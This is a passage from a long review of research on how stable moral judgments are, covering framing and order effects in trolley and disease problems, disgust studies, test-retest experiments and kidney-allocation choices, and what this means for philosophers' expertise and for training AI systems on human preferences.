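Four of the 30 effects in Demaree-Cotton's data came from changing who acts in the story, for example from "John" to "you". She suspected that this changes something morally relevant, since readers know more about their own motives than about John's. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the blog Daily Nous, reports a large experiment in which this change probably had no effect at all. Dropping the four results helps her case only slightly, raising her average from 80% to 81%.

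Outside the laboratory, several irrelevant influences presumably act at once. If each of three influences had an independent 20% chance of deciding the verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is above Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold. Demaree-Cotton replies that nobody has tested how such influences combine. They might overlap, with the same easily swayed people responding to all of them, or they might cancel out.

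Her average could also mean either that everyone is open to influence on a fifth of their judgments or that a fifth of people are open to it on all of theirs. She suspects that the truth is somewhere in between.

### Changes in strength

Someone can keep the same verdict but hold it much less firmly. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that such a change matters even if Demaree-Cotton is right about verdicts. He imagines John and Jane, who both think that claiming benefits without a legal entitlement is wrong and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, and Jane the reverse. They agree on both questions but would probably design different benefits systems.

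The same applies to moral dilemmas, where nearly everyone feels some pull in both directions. A person who would push the man off the footbridge still thinks that killing him is a reason not to do it. Her final view depends on which pull is stronger, so something that affects their strength could eventually change her view. Andow adds that a brief influence could have lasting results. A student whose weekly class on climate justice follows one on reproductive ethics might find some arguments less persuasive because of that order, choose a different essay topic, and end up working on different problems for years.

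Andow's evidence comes mostly from experiments in which people answered on a scale. In the Göttingen trolley study, order changed the ratings of the four affected cases by 0.74 to 0.95 standard deviations, all large effects. Andow may be right that the strength of a judgment is important, but these figures don't distinguish changes in strength from changes of verdict. In Switch, for example, order also reversed the majority verdict. Even when the average rating stays on one side of the scale, a few people may have reversed their verdicts while everyone else felt the same as before.

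Testing the same people in both conditions shows who changes their verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, a narrower claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's original one about moral intuitions in general.

McDonald and colleagues also found 19 articles that tested the same people under both descriptions. The average effect was 0.67, but this figure is on a different scale from the 0.50 for separate groups, so it does not mean that the effect was larger. Any effect here is striking, because people who saw both versions could have noticed that the two matched and repeated their first answer, and many evidently did not.

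### Swapping bodies

Governments have to make decisions like the one in the disease problem. Philosophers have found that much stranger cases also seem to call for opposite verdicts depending on how the cases are described.

In "The Self and the Future" (1970), the British philosopher Bernard Williams told one story twice. In the first telling, two people, A and B, enter a machine that moves each one's memories and character into the other's body. Before the swap, they learn that one body will afterward receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Each has to say, on purely selfish grounds, which body should get the money. It seems sensible for A to choose B's body, since the person in it will remember A's life. This suggests that a person whose memories move to another body moves with them.

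In the second telling, a man frightens you by saying that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first erase all your memories, which is hardly a comfort. He then says that he will give you someone else's memories, so that you will believe you are that person while he tortures you. This sounds like a further injury, not a reason to stop being afraid. Told this way, the case makes it seem that people stay with their bodies.

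Williams connected the two tellings with a series of small steps. A loses his memory, then also changes in character, then acquires invented memories, then memories that match B's life, then memories copied from B's brain. In the final step, B also receives A's memories, which is the exchange in the first telling. Williams could find no step at which A should stop fearing the torture.

Williams himself pointed out two differences between the descriptions. The second telling calls the victim "you" throughout, which assumes that you will still exist when the torture starts. It also leaves out the other person, who ends up with your memories. Some philosophers think this omission matters, because whether you survive in one body could depend on whether a better candidate exists elsewhere. But the final step brings the other person back in, so a reader who is still afraid at that point, and who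 chose the other body in the first telling, has judged the same events in conflicting ways.

In a 2010 study, Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno asked ordinary people an open-ended question about what a person needs in order to survive, and people tended to mention psychological characteristics such as memory. But when the question described a particular man who would lose his memories and then undergo something painful, people tended to say that he would still feel the pain. The framing affected people's answers, as Williams had expected. Nichols and Bruno also found that most people who had considered a conflicting case of this kind still held that psychological characteristics are essential, so the two answers were not equally firm.

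Nichols and Bruno's result is weaker evidence of a framing effect than the disease problem, because a general question and a particular case don't describe the same event. It is more like the experiment on Universe A, in which people denied that anyone there could be fully responsible but held Bill responsible for murder. Some respondents may also have answered a simpler question than the intended one, namely whether someone in that body could still feel pain after the memories were lost. The answer is obviously yes, and the man's name is the natural way to refer to whoever is in the body.

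### Entering and leaving the experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they would believe everything was real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

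In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked participants to imagine learning that they were already living in such a machine because of a mistake, and to choose whether to stay or return to reality. When they were told nothing about their life outside, 46% chose to stay. The share was 87% when they read that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and half when they read that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people simply valued reality above pleasant experiences, far more should have left, at least for Monaco. De Brigard suggested that people prefer the life they are used to, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

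If so, people who refuse to enter the machine may be attached to their present lives rather than to reality as such. That damages Nozick's argument, but it does not show that anyone's judgment is unstable, because someone who plugs in abandons her real family, while someone who unplugs loses everyone she has ever known, even if they were never real. A woman who cares most about the people and projects already in her life could consistently refuse both. The prison and Monaco versions also differ in an obviously relevant way, since it is reasonable to ask what reality is like before choosing it.

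Later researchers tried to remove status quo bias. In 2014 Dan Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches. Most people had rejected the machine in Nozick's version, but opinion about the stranger was divided almost evenly. This question is fairer, though it also leaves out the reader's own family and fears, which could be good reasons for refusing. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that produced pleasant experiences than to connect to a machine, though someone who takes the pill can still spend time with friends, unlike someone connected to the machine.

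The two cases in each of these pairs differ more than Programs A and C do. Still, the answers depend heavily on details that Nozick did not consider important, so a refusal to plug in does not directly measure how much people value reality. Inferring that it does is an error, but the people who answered may not have made any mistake. Contingent valuation raised the same difficulty, since respondents who offered the same amount to save two species or five may have had a reason that the researcher overlooked.

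### Disgust

Changing the setting avoids the problem of equivalence, because everyone reads the same words. Many of these experiments tested whether incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the case, makes people condemn an act more harshly. Early studies seemed to confirm that it does. Researchers disgusted people with hypnosis, a filthy desk, a bitter drink and a spray that smelled of flatulence, and reported harsher moral judgments each time.

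Larger studies then failed to find the same effects. Knobe describes two examples. In the first, people watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man falls into a toilet, and some then washed their hands. Washing made their moral judgments milder by 0.85 standard deviations in the original study, but the difference in the replication was 0.01. The second experiment compared a disgustingly bitter drink with a sweet one. In the original study, which divided 57 participants among three drinks, the bitter one made judgments harsher by 1.22 standard deviations. In a replication with 1,137 participants, the effect was negligible and in the opposite direction.

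In 2015 the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 51 studies of incidental disgust, with 5,102 participants. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and −0.01 after a correction for publication bias. In January 2025 Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini pooled 101 studies in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* and reported a larger effect, 0.40 on a nearly identical scale.

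Much of the disagreement comes from what they counted. Forty of the 101 studies did not make anyone feel disgusted. They measured how easily disgusted people were in general and compared this with their moral attitudes. Separating the studies gives a different picture:

| Studies in the 2025 meta-analysis | Number | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 101 | 0.40 |
| Disgust as a lasting trait | 40 | 0.54 |
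| Disgust produced in the experiment | 61 | 0.30 |
| – by tastes, smells, images or sounds | 17 | 0.41 |
| – by dirty surroundings | 7 | 0.05 |
| – by washing or reminders of cleanliness | 21 | 0.00 |

People who are easily disgusted may consistently condemn more acts than others do, so the results for this trait are not evidence of instability. The results also don't establish that disgust causes the condemnation, since a strict upbringing could produce both.

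Salvo and colleagues' effect of 0.30 for disgust produced in the experiment is still larger than Landy and Goodwin's 0.11. One likely reason is that experiments that find nothing are harder to publish, and Salvo and colleagues used only peer-reviewed publications in English, while Landy and Goodwin tried to include every available study. Salvo and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias, but they tested all 101 studies together, so the forty studies of the trait could have hidden a bias among the experiments. Their list also includes the small study of the bitter drink but not the large replication.

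They also counted more kinds of outcome, including political attitudes, religiosity, feelings of guilt and willingness to trust others. In some studies, the disgust was relevant to the judgment. The effect was 0.68 when both the disgust and the moral judgment were about other people. It was −0.03 in the eight studies where the disgust had no particular target and people judged others, which is the condition most similar to a bad smell in the room.

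The two meta-analyses therefore differ less than their headline figures suggest. Neither gives much evidence that a dirty desk changes people's judgments. Strong tastes and smells might have some effect, but results varied widely across the 17 studies used to estimate it, and the largest test of a disgusting drink found no effect.

### Foreign languages and distractions

In 2014 Albert Costa and his colleagues reported that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the case in a language they had learned later in life than in their native language. Meta-analyses have since found a small effect on average. The original study found no such difference for Switch. Order effects show the opposite pattern, shifting judgments about Switch but hardly changing judgments about Push. Judgments about a case may therefore be unaffected by one irrelevant factor but still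 change with another.

Researchers disagree about the cause. A foreign language may arouse less emotion, so the thought of pushing someone is less upsetting. Readers may also understand the case less well, and then the two groups would not be judging the same thing.

Distraction can slow moral judgments without changing them. In a 2008 study, Joshua Greene and colleagues had people judge moral dilemmas while numbers scrolled across the screen, and told them to press a button whenever they saw a 5. People took longer to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, but were no less likely to approve. Greene's team compared them to drivers who are delayed by roadworks but still reach their destination.

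### Knobe's case for stability

In his 2021 review, Knobe compares experiments that vary the text with experiments that keep the text fixed and vary the situation. When a replication project repeated experiments in philosophy that mostly varied the text, about 90% succeeded. Almost none of the experiments that varied only the situation have succeeded. The main exception he accepts is order effects with trolley cases, which occur only with particular sequences. Knobe expected most of the situational manipulations to work and says he has no idea why they did not.

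Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that framing effects need a different explanation from priming effects, because priming effects failed to replicate while framing effects held up. He uses "priming" to mean changing someone's judgments with an incidental cue, such as a hot cup of coffee or a picture of dollar bills. He rejects the view, once held by many psychologists, that the effects of wording and setting both show that small and barely noticeable influences easily change people's judgments.

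He suggests that people have several intuitions that contradict each other. In the disease problem, he finds three things obvious: the certain option is right in the version about saving lives, the gamble is right in the version about deaths, and the right answer cannot differ between the two. At least one of these must be false, but each intuition may be stable. He compares framing effects to a visual illusion, which persists even after the viewer knows it is an illusion. In his 2021 review, he notes that such effects appear in many cultures, which would be surprising if they came from passing moods.

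The comparison with an illusion is persuasive for intuitions but less so for the answers people give. People can revise a verdict, whereas they can't make two equal lines look equal by staring at them. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people's verdicts on morally equivalent pairs of cases became less inconsistent when they judged the cases again. Knobe could reply that these people still have both intuitions and have only stopped acting on one of them. But a questionnaire would then record a changed answer to a case whose facts hadn't changed.

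Whether the effects of wording count as instability is partly a matter of definition, since Knobe reserves the term for changes under identical wording. His distinction still matters in practice, because researchers who collect case judgments can worry less about the setting, such as the smell of the room, and more about how they word their questions. Putting the same question to a new group will not reveal the effect of its wording. If judgments about the disease problem are as stable as Knobe thinks, group after group will favor the certain option by about 72% to 28%, as long as the question mentions only lives saved. A researcher might take this highly reproducible result for a settled preference for safety.

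Using both wordings would reveal the conflict but not resolve it. If half of the participants saw each version, the combined figure would be 47%, the average of 72% and 22%, but the even split is arbitrary. The researcher has to find out which answer people would keep after seeing both versions, or accept that people have no single answer.

Knobe's evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from comparisons between groups. As with the quiet and noisy rooms imagined earlier, groups in a clean room and a filthy one could give the same totals even if the filth made some people harsher and others milder, or if people's answers changed from day to day for no identified reason.

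## Studies that ask the same person the same question again

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but protects against a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it. In the first round, 45.1% refused the vaccine. About three weeks later, the same people answered the same question, and 44.8% refused. Although the totals are similar, as many as 90% of the people could have changed their answers between rounds.

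When one person answers the same wording twice, a change in the answer has to come from the person, the occasion or the order of the questions. The person may have thought more about the case, or may never have had a settled view of it. She may also be tired or in a hurry on one occasion. Researchers can keep the order the same, or shuffle it so that its effects average out. They also leave time between sessions and try to disguise the repeated questions, to keep people from repeating an answer they remember.

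### Six dilemmas, a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six cases in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated whether the agent should do it, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "neither". Six to eight days later, they rated the same cases in the same order. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make the cases harder to recognize.

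| Case | What the agent would do to save five people | Changed their rating | Reversed their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Direct poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | Lure a shark toward one swimmer | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother her own baby to keep soldiers from hearing it | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a railroad car | 48% | 10% |
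| Transplant | Kill a patient for his organs | 30% | 8% |

On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a case, and 14% reversed their verdict by crossing the midpoint. Another 11% moved to or from the midpoint. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Most were unlike a move from 5 to 6, which may only reflect a slightly different use of the scale.

People reversed their judgments more often on the two cases in which the agent diverts a threat (Gas and Shark) than on the two in which the agent kills a bystander who was in no danger (Footbridge and Transplant). The order experiments found a similar pattern, with judgments about diverting a trolley shifting easily and judgments about pushing a man hardly shifting.

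Demaree-Cotton had wondered whether everyone is susceptible to irrelevant influences on some judgments, or whether a few people are susceptible on all of them. For changes over time, the first seems closer to the truth. More than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, but only about 5% reversed three or more. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on any given case, about 41% would have reversed none. The actual figure was 46%.

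The correlation between the two weeks' ratings of the dilemmas about sharks and poison gas was 0.66, within the range of 0.46 to 0.82 that earlier researchers had reported for questionnaires about general moral principles. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas with two such questionnaires directly and found answers to the dilemmas about as stable as answers to the questionnaires.

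Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked why people changed their verdicts. Philosophers would have little to worry about if people had found good reasons to change, but changes made for good reasons should last. When 241 of the participants answered again in a third week, those who had already reversed their verdict on a case had about five times the odds of reversing it again, returning to their original verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes did not generally persist.

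That conclusion may be too strong. By a rough calculation from their figures, people undid only about a third of their reversals the following week. Suppose a person's answers were like tosses of a weighted coin, with the same probability *p* of approving of the act each week. Anyone who reversed between the first two weeks must have answered yes then no, or no then yes, which are equally likely. The third answer would undo the reversal with probability *p* after yes-no and 1 − *p* after no-yes, which averages to one-half whatever *p* is. People went back less often than that, so some of the changes were probably more than momentary.

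Reasoning does not seem to explain most of the rating changes, though. Only 16% of participants reported that thinking about the cases or discussing them had changed their mind about any. These people made 17% of the rating changes between the first two weeks, so they hardly changed their ratings more than anyone else. More open-minded or reflective people did not consistently change their ratings more either. The self-reports are limited evidence, since people are often poor judges of why their opinions changed.

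### Choosing between kidney patients

In the dilemmas, people approved or rejected a single act. Developers who want an AI system to learn people's values more often have them choose between two options. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether such choices are stable in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney when only one is available. The question is unfamiliar because few people ever have to decide it, but it is not far-fetched, because hospitals face it regularly and it involves ordinary considerations, such as how long each patient has waited.

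Boerstler and colleagues had participants judge 60 pairs of fictional patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapped from left to right and their characteristics listed in a new order. The researchers analyzed the answers of 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, which described the patients in more detail.

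In the larger experiment, three of the repeated pairs had a fairly obvious answer, and people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. In the smaller experiment, only one pair really divided opinion, and people departed from their usual answer to it 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but the highest figure in the detailed results for controversial pairs is 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time.

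In one of the controversial pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The other would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependents. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, but on average each person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Most of the division therefore came from people who usually chose different patients, rather than from people who kept switching.

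In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version, with up to five sessions about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The people who stayed were probably more careful than those who dropped out, so the results may understate how often people in general change their answers.

Each session again had 60 pairs. The descriptions covered eight characteristics:

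- the number of children who depended on the patient;
- the years of life the patient would gain;
- drinks per day before the diagnosis;
- past violent crimes;
- obesity;
- the hours the patient could work each week after the transplant;
- years on the waiting list;
- the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney.

Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so each participant judged each pair six to ten times. Depending on the pair, participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers on average. Answers were most stable on the two pairs in which seven of the eight characteristics favored the same patient, and less stable where the advantages were evenly divided.

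### What the percentages mean

Both kidney studies measure response stability, which for a given person and pair is

response stability = (times the person chose their most frequent answer) / (times the person judged the pair).

If a woman judges the same pair ten times and chooses Patient A eight times, her response stability is 80%, and she counts as having changed 20% of her answers.

This score can make answers sound more stable than they are. Nobody can score below 50%, because the most frequent answer always makes up at least half, and chance usually pushes the score higher. Someone who tossed a fair coin for each answer would average 66% over six answers and 62% over ten, so a score of 80% is closer to coin tossing than to perfect stability. If an experimenter picked two of the woman's ten answers at random, they would differ with probability 2 × 8/10 × 2/9, or about 36%, not 20%.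 The percentages in the kidney studies therefore aren't directly comparable with the 14% of reversals in the dilemma study, where each person gave only two answers.

Keswani and colleagues looked for factors associated with low response stability. They scored the patients in the repeated pairs using the weight each person gave to each characteristic, which they estimated from that person's answers to the other pairs. People's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, which is how Keswani and colleagues define a difficult choice. Answers were also less stable when people spread their weight over more characteristics and, to a smaller extent, when they took longer to answer.

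Some of this may come from the method. If someone answered at random, their estimated weights would be small and fairly even, so they would seem to find every choice difficult and to consider every characteristic. But that can't explain why the same people were more stable on the lopsided pairs, which the researchers had designed in advance. Boerstler and colleagues, who adjusted for the overall size of each person's weights, also found more instability when the scores were close. The number of differences between the patients mattered much less. One of their obvious pairs differed in five characteristics, as many as the controversial ones, and people were 99% stable on it.

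In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, people judging the controversial pairs took between 9 and 10 seconds on average to give their usual answer, and between 11 and 14 seconds to give the other one. This counts against haste as the main cause of the changed answers. Longer deliberation may not have caused them either, since people also take longer over hard choices.

### From changed answers to changed models

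Someone could keep giving the same answers to six pairs while changing how she decides about others. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, which let them predict that person's choice for any pair of patients. They then compared the predictions of models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs. Model stability measures how much these predictions agree, corrected for chance. It is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance. Stability was slightly lower for sessions further apart, with a correlation of −0.12.

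Two models of the same person can disagree even if the person has not changed, because 60 answers are not enough to estimate the weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating participants who always followed one fixed rule. Models from different sessions of a simulated participant still agreed on only 89% of pairs in the larger experiment. For real participants the figure was 80%, only slightly higher than the 73% for models of two different people. If the simulated participants are comparable to real ones, more than half of the disagreement between a person's own models would have appeared even if the person had never wavered.

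Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median on each kind of stability, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models | People | How they tended to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few characteristics, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with a wider range of characteristics |
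| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many characteristics and kept their weights about the same |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most characteristics and changed their weights a great deal |

Because the dividing lines are medians, "unstable" here means only less stable than the typical participant.

AI models predicted some groups' choices better than others. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate small neural network on each person's answers, the networks made 16 more errors per 100 predictions for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. The difference was only 5 per 100 when they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on answers pooled from all the participants, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

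A network can have higher error without having learned less. If a man chooses Patient A 80% of the time, a network that has learned exactly this will predict A every time and be wrong in one case out of five. However, for the people who were unstable in both ways, error also tended to grow as they answered more questions after the training data ended. Random switching at a constant rate would not cause this increase, so some of these people had probably changed how they decided. A developer would have to choose which of their answers the system should follow.

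### Retest rates as a yardstick for AI

The largest recent retests come from researchers who use AI models to imitate individual survey respondents. To judge how well a model does, they first need to know how well people reproduce their own answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 Americans answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. People gave the same answer 81% of the time, compared with 27% expected from random guessing. The survey asks about people's backgrounds and behavior as well as their attitudes, so the rate for attitudes alone may be lower.

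Toubia and colleagues repeated 88 questions, including the one about the vaccine, and report an almost identical figure, 82%, but it measures something different because they gave partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, for example, someone who answered 5 and later 6 would score 83%. Random guessing scores 59% under this rule. People in the study by Park and colleagues covered about 74% of the distance from guessing to perfect consistency, and those in the study by Toubia and colleagues covered about 55%. The kind of question may explain part of the difference, because Toubia and colleagues mostly repeated questions about prices and classic experiments on bias, including the disease problem, where people are likely to construct their answers.

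The group results in those experiments hardly changed. People who read about deaths again favored the gamble more than people who read about lives saved, as Knobe would expect. Individual answers were less stable. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalyzed 49 of the items by measuring how far each person's answer was from the average answer to the same question. About 61% of the variance in these differences was stable over a median of four weeks.

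Park and colleagues divided their AI agents' accuracy in predicting people's answers by how consistently those people repeated their own answers, and reported a score of 85%. A later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports 83% for agents given only an interview with the person, and 86% for agents also given the person's survey answers. An agent can score above 100% on this measure if a person's answers vary. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question with a probability of 80% each time. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, but an agent that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, for a score of about 118%.

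AI models can also be more consistent than people without resembling them. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models stood in for survey respondents, and 23 of them were at least as consistent across repeated runs as a published benchmark for people. The paper distinguishes such consistency from answering as a human would.

### Slips, changes of mind and near-ties

When someone gives a different answer the second time, she may have made a mistake, such as misreading a number or clicking on the wrong patient. She may have changed her mind. She may also find the two options so nearly equal that she could choose either.

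Simple slips probably explain little of the instability in the kidney studies. In their larger experiment, Boerstler and colleagues followed every choice with a message that named the patient about to receive the kidney and let participants go back. Participants did so less than 2% of the time, even on controversial pairs. Clicking errors and wandering attention should affect easy choices about as often as hard ones, but people departed from their usual answer to the obvious pairs at most 1% of the time. Misreading is harder to rule out. Someone who reads 10 years as 20 may well change their answer on a close pair, but not on a lopsided one, and a message that only names the chosen patient won't reveal the mistake.

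People who change their minds should show a different pattern of answers from people who find the options nearly equal. If one man chooses Patient A five times and then Patient B five times, while another answers A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, B, A, the first seems to have changed his mind and the second seems torn or indifferent. Response stability is 50% for both because it ignores the order of the answers. But a short sequence is weak evidence about one person even when the order is taken into account. Of the 64 possible sequences of six answers, 10 contain exactly one switch, so someone answering by coin toss would appear to have changed his mind once and for all about 16% of the time.

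More answers would help with that, but they wouldn't show why he changed. The participants who gave the most stable answers relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, or may have become tired and begun to ignore the rest. Both would produce the same choices. If people had worked out their priorities, the later answers would represent them better, and if they were tired, the earlier ones would.

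The kidney studies also made people choose between patients, which is a problem when the choice is nearly a tie. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims still has to pick one, and she may pick the other next time without having changed her view. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that such a person could have a perfectly consistent way of deciding. The dilemma study let people answer "neither", but many of them still moved from one side to the other.

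Indifference is also hard to distinguish from a weak preference or from having no view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for people whose ratings developers use to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A, but she may also have no preference and be responding to something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Someone who always picked the option on the left would choose A 75% of the time if A appeared there three times out of four. Shuffling the positions, as both kidney studies did, would expose that habit, but some other irrelevant influences are harder to vary in this way.

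Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people to explain their choices as well as recording them. Explanations would help most where the choices fit opposite interpretations, such as that people were getting tired or that their views were becoming clearer. But explanations are not a record of how people decided. The researchers asked participants who had finished all five sessions to rate how much each characteristic had influenced their choices. The ratings matched the choices least well among people with the most stable answers, who said they had considered more characteristics than their choices suggested.

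## Whether expertise, reflection and practice steady the answers

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public who answered soon after reading a case. Philosophers who rely on case judgments can reply that order or wording may shift these people's answers but not those of trained or careful people. If they are right, anyone who collects judgments could avoid much of the instability by asking experts or giving people time to think.

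The part of this reply that concerns training is known as the expertise defense. Rini describes the comparison behind it in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*: ordinary people's mistakes in mathematics or physics are no reason to doubt mathematicians or physicists, so perhaps their mistakes about thought experiments are no reason to doubt philosophers. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich point out that the defense requires philosophers' intuitions to be better than other people's, not just different, and in particular less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

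### Philosophers as participants

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether expertise steadies moral judgments by giving professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of cases in varying orders. Some were trolley cases. Others concerned moral luck, as when two drunk drivers are equally reckless but only one kills somebody. The rest contrasted doing harm with allowing it, for example snatching a life preserver from a drowning person versus failing to offer one's own. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other two groups.

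Afterward, participants said whether they accepted general principles related to the cases. Of the philosophers who had read Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. People who read Push first tend to rate the two cases alike, and the philosophers then seem to have chosen a principle to match their ratings. But order affected the philosophers' views only on double effect and moral luck, not on doing and allowing, while the reverse was true for non-philosophers.

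Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers every chance to do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other case, either Push or a version called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The scale ran from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"), with 4 meaning neither. The averages for all participants were these:

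| Case | Rating when it came first | Rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

As in earlier experiments, order affected ratings of Switch most, shifting them by 0.62 standard deviations, enough to take the average from mildly good to mildly bad. Ratings of Push shifted by 0.18 standard deviations, which smaller studies could easily have missed. Order affected philosophers' ratings no less than other people's, although the experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small advantage for philosophers.

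Knowing the subject well did not help either. More than three-quarters of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they already had a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave both trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the remaining philosophers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the specialists may not be more susceptible to order effects, but there is little sign that their expertise protected them.

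The same people then chose between a certain option and a gamble in two problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. One problem described the options by lives saved and the other by deaths. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers favored the gamble when the problem mentioned deaths, and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap of 47 percentage points is close to the 50 points in the original experiment, even though 62% of them said they knew about framing effects.

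These results also bear on David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should affect people's choices in the same way whether a problem comes first or second, but choices were closer to an even split on the second problem. They would also have expected a smaller effect among experts, who presumably know that the numbers are meant as exact.

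A new experiment failed to replicate one finding from 2012, that the order of the trolley cases affected how often philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect. This time, 59% endorsed it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second. Horne and Livengood had accepted the earlier result as a genuine order effect, so the failure to replicate it weakens the best evidence that these shifts are more than learning. The failure isn't conclusive, because the new experiment put the disease and meltdown problems between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and only 66 philosophers took it under conditions close to the original ones.

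Another result suggests that philosophers' principles depend somewhat on which cases they have read. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that it is morally better to harm someone face to face than in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable difference. Perhaps philosophers try harder to make their principles fit their verdicts. If so, training could allow an unstable verdict about one case to affect a person's general views.

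### What philosophical training could teach

Years of practice with arguments may not help, because in many fields practice doesn't produce expertise. In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) object that the expertise defense needs evidence for its assumption that philosophical training protects people from the mistakes undergraduates make. They cite psychological research showing that people are generally poor at predicting who will become an expert and under what conditions. Training makes people reliably better at chess, physics and weather forecasting, but experience seems to bring little improvement in stockbroking, psychiatry or polygraph testing.

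The main difference between a weather forecaster's practice and a philosopher's is feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and gets hundreds of such checks a year. A philosopher who judges that Mr. Truetemp doesn't know the temperature never finds out whether she was right. She can learn whether her colleagues agree, but they may have learned their answers from the same books.

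Timothy Williamson, who defends philosophers' skill with thought experiments, thinks this standard is too high. He compares philosophy students to law students, who learn to apply general concepts carefully to particular cases, and says nobody claimed the gap between professional philosophers and undergraduates was as wide as that between chess grandmasters and beginners. His point is reasonable for skill in general, but the defense works only if philosophers' skill reduces the influence of order and wording, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it did in the cases they tested.

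Philosophers have done slightly better on other tasks. In an experiment that Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann described on Daily Nous, moral philosophers and laypeople judged five stories, each designed around a different known bias. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, which for half of them ended "which will result in the five swimmers being saved" and for the rest ended with the fisherman being killed.

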